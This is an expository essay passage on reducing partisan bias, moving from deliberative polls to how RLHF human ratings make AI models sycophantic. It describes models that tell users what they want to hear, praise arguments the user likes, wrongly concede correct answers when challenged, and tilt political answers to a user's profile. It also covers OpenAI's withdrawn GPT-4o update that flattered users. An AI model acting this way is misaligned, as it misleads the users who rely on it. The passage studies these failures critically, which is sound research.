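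In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas for America in One Room. They discussed 47 policy proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13. Advisers with opposing views had checked the briefing materials for balance. Trained moderators raised arguments on both sides without revealing their own opinions, and over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The groups also questioned panels of opposing experts. Nobody voted or had to declare a final position, and participants recorded their opinions only in confidential questionnaires. A separate group of 844 voters from the same survey panel answered the questionnaire twice without attending.

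Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of these, and the convergence was statistically significant on 20 when compared with the control group, whose views hardly changed. The 20 include one proposal on which both parties became more favorable and ended up on the same side.

Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. Averaged over the 26 proposals, the gap between the parties narrowed more modestly, from 3.9 to 3.0 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of another 21 proposals, which had been less polarized to begin with.

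The comparison with the control group showed a significant effect on all 26 polarized proposals. It is a fairer test than the more dramatic-looking results for people who started at 0 or 10. Both parties' extremes moved inward on every proposal, but someone at the end of a scale can only move inward, and extreme answers tend to soften when people answer a second time.

Participants also came to like their opponents more. On a 100-point warmth scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings changed by less than one point.

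Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) tracked the same people in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* and combined each participant's answers on the polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the changes in these scores beside the average distance between the parties, calculated from the 2021 results.

| Issue | Distance between parties, before and after | Average shift after the weekend | Shift remaining ten months later |
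|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 3.8 to 2.5 | 1.17 left | 0.34 left |
| Environment | 4.1 to 3.7 | 0.13 left | 0.07 right |
| Economy | 3.7 to 2.7 | 0.53 right | 0.07 right |
| Health care | 4.2 to 3.1 | 0.23 left | 0.22 left |
| Foreign policy | 4.1 to 3.2 | 1.00 left | 0.16 left |

Most of the change had disappeared by July 2020, and the rest could no longer be distinguished from changes in the control group. The deliberators did vote differently from the control group that November, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater interest in politics. They argue that the fading of opinions doesn't matter if the aim is to consult the public, because the useful verdict is the one people give while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a single verdict is all that is wanted. But the fading also means that the weekend did not make the participants permanently more moderate, and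 people who judged carefully there may not do so at home.

Fishkin's team repeated the exercise in Philadelphia in June 2025. *America in One Room* (2025), the organizers' summary, reports that 175 Pennsylvania voters deliberated and 502 served as a control group. They answered questions about 65 proposals, according to Stanford University's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*. Votebeat (2025) reported that the findings suggested a possible route to compromise on election rules, a bitter subject in the state. The sample was a third the size of the one in Dallas, so estimates for each party are less precise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the setting as very controlled and unlike what most voters normally encounter.

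### Which features matter

Sunstein's like-minded groups and Fishkin's meetings differ in almost every respect that might affect the outcome.

| | Like-minded group | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly share a view | Random sample, randomly assigned to groups |
| Arguments | Whatever members bring | Checked materials for and against, with opposing experts |
| Discussion | Majority can dominate | Neutral moderator raises both sides |
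| Final opinion | Visible to the group | Confidential |

Because the organizers changed all of these at once, America in One Room can't show which one shifted participants' opinions. Earlier deliberative polls that separated these factors found that people who received only the information changed their opinions little, which suggests that discussion matters. Fishkin and colleagues also argue that information alone tends to backfire on partisans. That argument is weaker, because Guess and Coppock's larger experiment on the death penalty found that both sides moved toward the evidence they read.

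Fishkin and colleagues believe that the format encourages accuracy goals, because participants feel that their views count and have to give reasons to people who disagree. Kunda's review supports part of this. But Fishkin and colleagues did not measure anyone's goals, and people might have converged because they heard good arguments for the first time. If so, their original disagreement came more from one-sided information than from a wish to believe. Which explanation is right affects what a similar exercise could achieve with people who already know both sides' arguments well.

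People willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be more open than most to changing their minds. The organizers checked how well the sample represented American voters, but checks on age or party can't fully rule out this difference.

### Agreement and accuracy

Discussion can bring people into agreement while making them less accurate on average. If one voter gives a false claim a 20% chance of being true, another gives it 80%, and discussion brings both to 70%, they agree but are on average further from the truth than before.

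Most of the proposals in Dallas had no correct answer to check the participants against. On immigration, nearly all of the convergence came from Republicans, while Democrats moved further from the middle on most questions. The better arguments may have won, the experts on one side may have been more persuasive, or participants may have responded strongly to stories about undocumented relatives and friends, which came up in the discussions. Opinions about the economy moved right over the same weekend, so the whole event was not simply tilted left. But a tilt could differ by topic, and it would be impossible to detect from opinion data alone.

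*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the results of a deliberative poll as a hypothetical claim about what the whole public would think under stated good conditions, and acknowledges that organizers must keep questioning whether the conditions are good. This is more modest than claiming that the participants are right. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if deliberation changes minds a great deal, people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and may not feel that it represents them.

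The legal experiment has a similar limit. Judges with different values mostly gave the same rulings, which Kahan and colleagues take as a sign of sound professional judgment. The design shows that the rulings did not depend on irrelevant politics, but not that they were correct, because the laws were ambiguous and a whole profession can share a mistaken habit.

### Choosing people by how they think

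Legal training takes years, and a deliberative poll needs a hotel, experts and moderators. It would be cheaper to give people a questionnaire and pick those who seem least likely to be one-sided.

Choosing people for actively open-minded thinking, the obvious trait to look for, should produce more accurate judges, because the trait is associated with better judgments of what is true. It is much less certain that these judges would be more even-handed. Some studies have linked the trait to less motivated reasoning, but neither Stanovich and Toplak nor Hubeny and colleagues found that it reliably protects people from myside bias.

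Kahan has proposed that science curiosity, the disposition to seek out scientific information for pleasure, might counter this bias. In 2017 he and other colleagues reported that political disagreement over risks such as climate change was greater among people with more scientific knowledge, but not among people with more curiosity. In an experiment, curious participants were also more willing to read a surprising news story that went against their politics. This is promising because Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students did the opposite. But a curious person could still judge an unwelcome article unfairly after choosing to read it.

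A questionnaire may also favor one side. Stanovich and Toplak's older scale put religious people at a disadvantage, and even with better wording, open-mindedness correlated at −0.20 with religious belief. A correlation of that size would matter a lot for selection. Suppose a population has two equally large camps, scores in each follow a bell curve of the same width, and someone picks the top tenth of scorers. If the correlation between score and camp is 0.20, about 67% of those chosen will come from one camp. If it is 0.42, as with the older wording, about 85% will.

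Some of that imbalance might reflect a real difference in open-mindedness between the camps. The questionnaire can't settle this, because its designers decided what counts as an open-minded answer. Partisans are unlikely to settle it either, since in Kahan's 2013 experiment, people's opinion of a supposed test of open-mindedness depended on which side they had heard did better on it.

Recruiters could test candidates directly instead of relying on self-report, for example by having them evaluate studies with the same flaws but opposite conclusions. They would probably have to repeat the test for each topic, because Stolp and colleagues found that people with a large bias on one topic were hardly more likely to have a large bias on another.

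## 2022 to 2026: how human ratings teach AI models to agree with people

Developers already train AI models on human judgments, typically from crowd workers who compare two answers or users who click a thumbs-up. These raters don't take part in a balanced discussion before giving their judgments.

### From ratings to reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe its main steps:

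1. People see two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The AI model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In the most common version of the second step, the scores r(A) and r(B) predict choices through this formula:

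probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores 0.41 higher should win 60% of the time.

A rater may pick an answer because it is accurate or because it says what she already thinks, but the reward model's training data show only which answer she picked. If many raters favor answers they already agree with, the reward model predicts their choices best by giving those answers higher scores.

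Training can then turn a small preference into a large one. In Shapira and colleagues' idealized version of the third step, β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores:

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × score)

Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time before training. The table shows how often it would agree after training if all answers that agree with the user had one score and all answers that correct the user had another.

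| Training pressure (β) | Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time | Raters choose the agreeing answer 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 5 | 76% | 14% |
| 10 | 96% | 5% |

A modest majority of raters who prefer agreement can thus produce a model that almost always agrees, while a slight preference for corrections has the opposite effect. Shapira and colleagues add that training changes little if the model already gives nearly the same verdict every time, because there are few alternative answers to reinforce.

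Ratings could make a model's political answers one-sided in two ways. If raters prefer answers that match the beliefs of the person in the conversation, the model learns sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they already believe or want to hear. A supporter and an opponent of stricter gun laws would then get different answers. If raters instead prefer answers that match their own opinions, and most of them share an opinion, the model learns to give that opinion to everyone.

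When people rate answers to their own messages, the reward model can learn to match answers to a user's politics if the message reveals them. Otherwise, it can only learn which answers raters like on average.

### Early evidence of sycophancy

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models trained with human feedback. According to Sharma and colleagues, the models showed sycophancy on multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy. Shapira and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that larger models are more sycophantic. But the tests were artificial and did not establish whether human ratings had caused the behavior.

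Sharma and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for this behavior in more ordinary tasks. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said she liked it and less if she said she disliked it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

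Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the ratings. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how much each feature affected the chance that people chose an answer, with the other features held equal.

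The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although authoritativeness sometimes mattered more. Raters also favored truthful answers.

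This is evidence of a mild preference for agreement, but the feature was broad. It covered the user's "preferences" as well as her beliefs and biases, so an answer could count as agreeing with her just because it followed her request.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed with the user, each chosen from 4,096 drafts. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a short, unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still won 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore mostly reflects how strongly raters and reward models favor answers with an explanation.

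Crowd workers made the same kind of choice between a falsehood and an explained correction. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder questions. They were not the users in these conversations, and Sharma and colleagues did not let them look anything up. A worker who already believed the falsehood and one who was persuaded by a convincing argument for it would both have chosen it, so their choices can't show how much prior belief contributed.

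The effects of training on these scores were mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat her mistake. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

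### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were simultaneous, the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

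OpenAI's release shows that user approval is a poor test for sycophancy. Beforehand, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests of its behavior looked good. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the positive response from users.

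### How much raters reward agreement

An answer that agrees with a user may be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets of human choices. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored every answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the AI grader matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time.

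The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. "Contested" claims are those with substantial expert disagreement or evidence on both sides.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers asked to imagine they were the user | 10.6 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 3.4 |
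| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 | 14.2 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is often appropriate. This fairly describes the averages, partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Mathematically, a 59% preference could still have a large effect on a model if the reward captures it and training optimizes strongly for that reward.

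Contested moral claims are the closest category to political argument, and in the first two datasets raters favored agreement more on these claims than they did overall. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is even more worrying, because the user needed correcting in these cases.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such differences arise because raters partly reward agreement with themselves, so people who rate answers to their own messages should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters. They did not test this. The figures on moral claims fit the conjecture, since Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own messages. But across all claims the gap was larger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in many other ways, including the instructions to raters and the kinds of questions people asked.

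Researchers measured whether existing reward models favor agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to each factual question and generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, publicly available reward models gave the endorsements higher average scores. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but a user can't tell whether hers is one of them.

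Using an AI judge instead of human raters doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to favor agreement. They trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasis increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppression. However, they had deliberately chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

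### Why agreement looks like quality

Experiments that assign people to different chatbots can show whether agreement itself raises ratings. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

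People who talked to the agreeing version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. Because the disagreeing version took the opposite side instead of staying neutral, some of the difference may reflect dislike of being criticized.

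Cheng and colleagues also checked whether participants' personality, age, gender, attitude to AI or experience with it changed the effect on ratings. They found no trait that reliably did. The traits they checked did not include political views or reflective capacity.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, questioned their views or had no special instructions (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). A comparison group talked about cats and dogs. Later experiments covered abortion, immigration and health care, and used newer models.

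Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and saw them as unbiased, but saw the ones that disagreed as highly biased. The disagreeing chatbots were biased, because the researchers had told them to push in one direction, but participants missed the same one-sidedness in the chatbots that agreed with them. A rater who sincerely tries to reward the less biased answer could therefore reward the one that agrees with her.

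The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because the agreeing chatbots presented one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversations mainly because the chatbots validated them. People may therefore approve of an answer for one part of it and change their beliefs because of another.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that selective evidence can mislead people even when every statement is true. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Ordinary chatbots behaved like chatbots told to supply examples that confirmed the participant's guess. Only 5.9% of people using an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers. Raters would have trouble penalizing this selection of evidence, since each example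 may be accurate.

### Sycophancy in recent models

Recent studies have found that models still adjust their answers to the user. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer to be wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot that had not been told to flatter people was more likely to agree than disagree with them in all 30 decision tasks.

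Models are more likely to agree inappropriately when they have information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite such agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message increased it by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations that revealed a personality also increased it, even if they came from a different person, but a long analytical text slightly reduced it.

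*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives the clearest political example. The researchers gave models a short biography of the user before asking them about policy. Liberal and conservative biographies moved the answers in opposite directions, while race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Some models often refused to answer, but the political effect remained when the researchers compared only questions that a model had answered for users of different political views.

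These shifts are good evidence that models adapt to the person in the conversation, because a model that had only absorbed its raters' politics would give liberals and conservatives the same answer. The shifts don't show that ratings taught models to adapt, since models also learn from human writing in which people adjust to their audience.

### Whether models absorb raters' opinions

There is less evidence that models absorb raters' shared opinions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate AI answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, then trained models on the ratings of different groups.

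Conservatives rated the same answers as about 27% more emotionally aware and 28% more sensitive than liberals did. The two groups' ratings of toxicity, stereotyping and helpfulness did not differ reliably. Across seven models, training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness produced answers that scored about 5 percentage points higher on that quality than training on conservatives' ratings (P = 0.010).

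The political makeup of a group of raters can thus affect a model's behavior. But emotional awareness is a matter of tone, and a model could sound more caring without changing its position on any policy. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its standard for emotional awareness may have been closer to the liberal raters' standard. Raters within each political group also disagreed a great deal, so politics explains only part of their preferences.

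According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Stanford's business school reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

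The shared lean could come from raters, if most of them leaned left and the models learned from them. It could also come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates them, or from rules that developers write. On some topics accurate answers may look partisan because the evidence favors one party's position. The survey measured how answers looked to people, so it can't distinguish these causes.

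Democrats were willing to see a pro-Democratic slant, but Rathje and colleagues found that people overlook bias in their own favor. This apparent conflict may come from the difference in tasks. The slant survey asked people to compare answers side by side and look for partisanship, while Rathje's participants had just talked with a chatbot that took their side. People may notice a slant toward their own side more easily when they can compare it with an alternative.

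The survey also found that telling models to be neutral reduced the slant users perceived, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. This is evidence against the idea that people reward only agreement, although Republicans would also have found the more neutral answers more agreeable.

Raters with different politics sometimes prefer the same kind of answer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate short notes that correct or add context to posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI-written notes higher on average than human-written ones, though they may still have been biased about particular notes.

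### How judges' first beliefs affect their verdicts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured what raters believed before they read any AI answers. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged specific claims about the disease true or false, heard from AI advisers, and then judged them again.

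In one part of the study, a single adviser argued either that the claim was true or that it was false, and was wrong about half the time. The table, calculated from Rahman and colleagues' results, shows how often judges ended up agreeing with the adviser.

| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser supported the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
| Adviser opposed the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% |

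Judges were much more likely to end up agreeing with an adviser who had supported their first answer, especially when the adviser was wrong. An AI model rewarded according to their verdicts could therefore score well by repeating what judges already believed. But three-quarters of the judges who began with a wrong answer accepted a correction, and half of those who began with the right answer let a wrong adviser talk them out of it.

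Some of this may come from well-founded prior beliefs, and the study doesn't show that either camp was more biased. When two advisers argued opposite sides, mainstream judges got 71% of their final verdicts right and skeptical judges got 69%. These figures don't show whether each group's remaining mistakes favored its own view of the pandemic.

The judges who heard two advisers came closest to giving considered judgments. They followed three rounds of argument, could question both sides and had to justify their verdicts in writing. But each person judged alone, and Rahman and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts.

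None of the studies described here used raters who had deliberated together, and none reported whether people with greater reflective capacity reward agreement more or less than others. The studies also did not test whether a model trained on the ratings of careful, reflective people would be less sycophantic or lean less toward its raters' shared opinions.

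## What a reward from reflective judges would favor

Developers who want a better reward than crowd workers' choices could pay careful, reflective people for considered judgments and train AI models on those. Moral philosophers described such judges decades before anyone thought of training AI models on their judgments.

### From moral philosophy to AI training

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed testing moral principles by collecting the considered judgments of competent judges and looking for principles that would reproduce them. A competent judge, in his sense, has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case and is willing to reconsider her opinion. She can imagine what each conflicting interest means to the people who have it, and she knows her own leanings and tries to allow for them.

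Rawls deliberately left the judge's moral principles out of this definition. If judges had to accept certain principles to count as competent, their support for those principles would prove nothing.

He also set seven conditions for a considered judgment. The judge must face no consequences for her verdict and gain nothing from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and she must have looked into the facts and heard all sides. She must feel certain, and she must not be consciously applying an ethical principle. Other competent judges must also reach the same verdict in similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and a third can't decide, none of their verdicts counts.

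That last condition would exclude most questions that divide political camps, so a developer who followed Rawls strictly would have no reward for the topics on which ideological bias is most likely.

Proposals for AI are more ambitious. Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people's direct answers about values reflect quick impressions, prejudice and ignorance. They suggest aiming for the answers people would give if they were free of these limits and had unlimited time to think. Nobody can collect such answers, so they propose approximating them with a debate. Two AI models argue for different answers, a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

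Irving and Askell recognize that the outcome of a debate depends on the judge. If a biased judge accepts correction, a debater can win by pointing out her bias, but if she enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, the models will learn to confirm them. Their intuition is that debate reduces bias in judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies it in judges below that threshold, but they note that the threshold could differ from question to question. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as earlier researchers found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

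Others have applied the idea to philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, recommends that developers use the best human evaluations of philosophical reasoning, including reasoning that people could not have produced themselves, and then use AI assistance to go beyond human ability. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI models, that the improved models grade the next generation, and so on. The graders should reward skill, not agreement, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion may be a sign of bad reasoning. That exception could lead graders to favor conclusions they find congenial, because people on opposite sides of a question disagree about which conclusions are absurd.

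### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of the kind these proposals need. Raters read a short text defending a position, then a critique of that text. They score the critique on several qualities, such as how central the point it attacks is to the text and how successful the attack is. The topics include ethics, politics and AI safety. Rating a short pair of texts takes about 5–15 minutes.

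The team's main assumption is that people can agree on how good an argument is without agreeing on its conclusion. One example is an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise tacitly assumes the moral claim, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

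Politics is unlikely to affect anyone's view of Aunt Dahlia, but a rater's convictions can more easily affect how they judge other texts. One text argues that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of it appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. A rater must decide whether to score this critique as it first appears or to take into account the well-known objections to that view. The raters did not always agree, and someone who already rejects the view will find it natural to count the objections.

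Four to six people also rated a test set of 52 critiques separately and then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Their ratings ended up close on most critiques, including one whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected. Three large disagreements remained, one of them about how compelling an imagined case was. Cooper and colleagues admit that their intuitions influenced their ratings of such cases, but they considered this a much smaller source of disagreement than differences of interpretation. These results are encouraging, but most of the raters were the dataset's authors, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results.

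By August 2026 the dataset had 1,461 critiques, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses the dataset as the largest part of a test of AI models. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score on this part is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation isn't affected by how harsh the experts are in general. But if they rate critiques of views they dislike more generously, a model has to copy that pattern to get full marks.

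### A simple model of a biased score

An invented example shows how much such a tendency could matter. Suppose that a judge scores answers by this formula:

score = a × quality + b × congeniality

Congeniality is +1 if the answer suits the judge's side and −1 if it doesn't. The weights a and b measure how strongly her score responds to quality and to congeniality. The numbers that follow illustrate the logic and are not estimates of anyone's bias.

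Answer B is better than answer A by 0.2, but A suits the judge and B doesn't. If a is 1, B's quality puts it 0.2 ahead. For congeniality, the judge adds b to A's score and subtracts b from B's, which shifts the comparison by 2b in A's favor. She therefore prefers A, the worse answer, when b is greater than 0.1.

If several judges average their scores, the biases of judges on opposite sides partly cancel. When a share p of the panel is on A's side, A gains 2b × (2p − 1). With 80% on A's side, A gains 1.2b, so the panel prefers the worse answer once b exceeds about 0.17. On an evenly split panel, A gains nothing and the better answer scores higher. If the judges vote instead, everyone on A's side votes for A once b exceeds 0.1, so the panel with the 80% majority picks the worse answer at a lower level of bias than it would by averaging.

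The rival accounts of reflection make different predictions about a and b. In the table, 80% of the panel is on one side, and hasty judges have a = 1 and b = 0.15. An AI model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. Training then follows Shapira and colleagues' idealized formula with a pressure (β) of 10.

| Judges | a | b | Model gives the better answer when it is 0.2 better but the majority dislikes it | Model gives the majority's answer when both are equally good |
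|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 0.15 | 55% | 86% |
| Reflective, if reflection raises a alone | 2 | 0.15 | 90% | 86% |
| Reflective, if it raises both equally | 2 | 0.30 | 60% | 97% |
| Reflective, if it raises b more | 2 | 0.60 | 4% | over 99% |

If the motivated-reflection hypothesis is right and reflection raises b more than a, using reflective judges makes the reward much worse. The trained model will then almost never give the better answer when the majority dislikes it.

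Many of the human studies, most clearly the 2023 replication of the handgun experiment, found something close to the equal-help pattern. In the model, this roughly corresponds to a higher a with an unchanged b, which improves the reward a great deal. The trained model gives the better but unwelcome answer 90% of the time instead of 55%, but it still takes the majority's side 86% of the time when the two answers are equally good. This lean could become more important as AI models improve, because when a model can write an excellent essay for either side, the difference in quality will often be too small to outweigh b.

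In the pooled headline experiments, sensitivity to truth and partisan bias grew in about the same proportion, which fits the case where both weights rise equally. Judges in that case rank answers as hasty judges do, but with less random variation. Training on their scores has the same effect as training twice as hard on the hasty judges' scores, so a developer who halved the training pressure would return to 55% and 86%.

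The formula works only if an answer has a quality apart from what the judges think of it. Carlsmith doubts that this is always true in ethics. He gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He suggests that people could extend the same moral ideas to this case in different ways without any of them being objectively mistaken. On a question like that, nobody can say how much of a judge's score is bias, and choosing the judges means choosing whose values the AI model learns.

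### What a majority adds

Irving and Askell mention another threshold, from Condorcet's jury theorem, that applies to groups of judges. If 15 judges decide independently and each is right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. With 101 judges, the figures are about 84% and 16%. A large panel therefore magnifies its judges' slight tendency to be right or wrong.

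One half is also where reflection could do the most good. The table applies the theorem to three of the invented accuracy patterns used earlier to distinguish the rival accounts, with all 15 judges on the same side.

| Judges | One judge: congenial / uncongenial | Majority of 15: congenial / uncongenial | Congeniality effect, one judge to majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 60% / 40% | 79% / 21% | 20 to 57 points |
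| Reflective, equal help | 80% / 60% | over 99% / 79% | 20 to 21 points |
| Reflective, help only when congenial | 80% / 40% | over 99% / 21% | 40 to 78 points |

With equal help, a reflective judge is right more often than not even when the truth is unwelcome, so a majority vote corrects many individual mistakes on both sides. Hasty judges are usually wrong when the truth is unwelcome, so their majority is wrong even more often than they are individually. A developer who plans to combine verdicts therefore needs to know how often judges are right when the truth is unwelcome, which can't be determined from the size of the congeniality effect alone.

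These gains depend on the judges making mistakes independently. An accuracy of 60% on unwelcome answers might mean that each judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question. It might also mean that nearly all the judges are right on six questions in ten and wrong on the other four, because they have read the same books or trust the same experts. In the second case, the majority is right on only about 60% of the questions, however many judges vote.

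### Panels with both sides on them

Recruiting equal numbers of judges from each side removes the lean in the simple model if both sides are equally biased. But if b is 0.3 on one side and 0.1 on the other, an evenly split panel still leans toward the more biased side. With a = 1, an answer that this side dislikes has to be 0.2 better than one it likes to get the same score.

Very partisan judges also make it harder to tell which answer is better, even when their biases cancel. Suppose judges choose between answers A and B instead of scoring them, and their choices follow the usual formula for reward models. If b is zero, the better answer is chosen 55% of the time. On an evenly split panel with b = 2, it is chosen 50.4% of the time, and the developer needs far more ratings to detect that it is better.

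A panel is also balanced only on the division its organizers thought of. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still consist entirely of well-educated Americans who are comfortable with technology. No opposing judges would offset the beliefs they all share, so those beliefs would fully affect the reward, and the panel's agreement would make its judgments look reliable.

Instead of balancing the panel, a developer can give credit for agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the rating system on X, works this way. Its software predicts each rating with this equation:

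predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a constant for all ratings
- i_u is how generous user u tends to be
- i_n is how much raters like note n, whatever their viewpoint
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match

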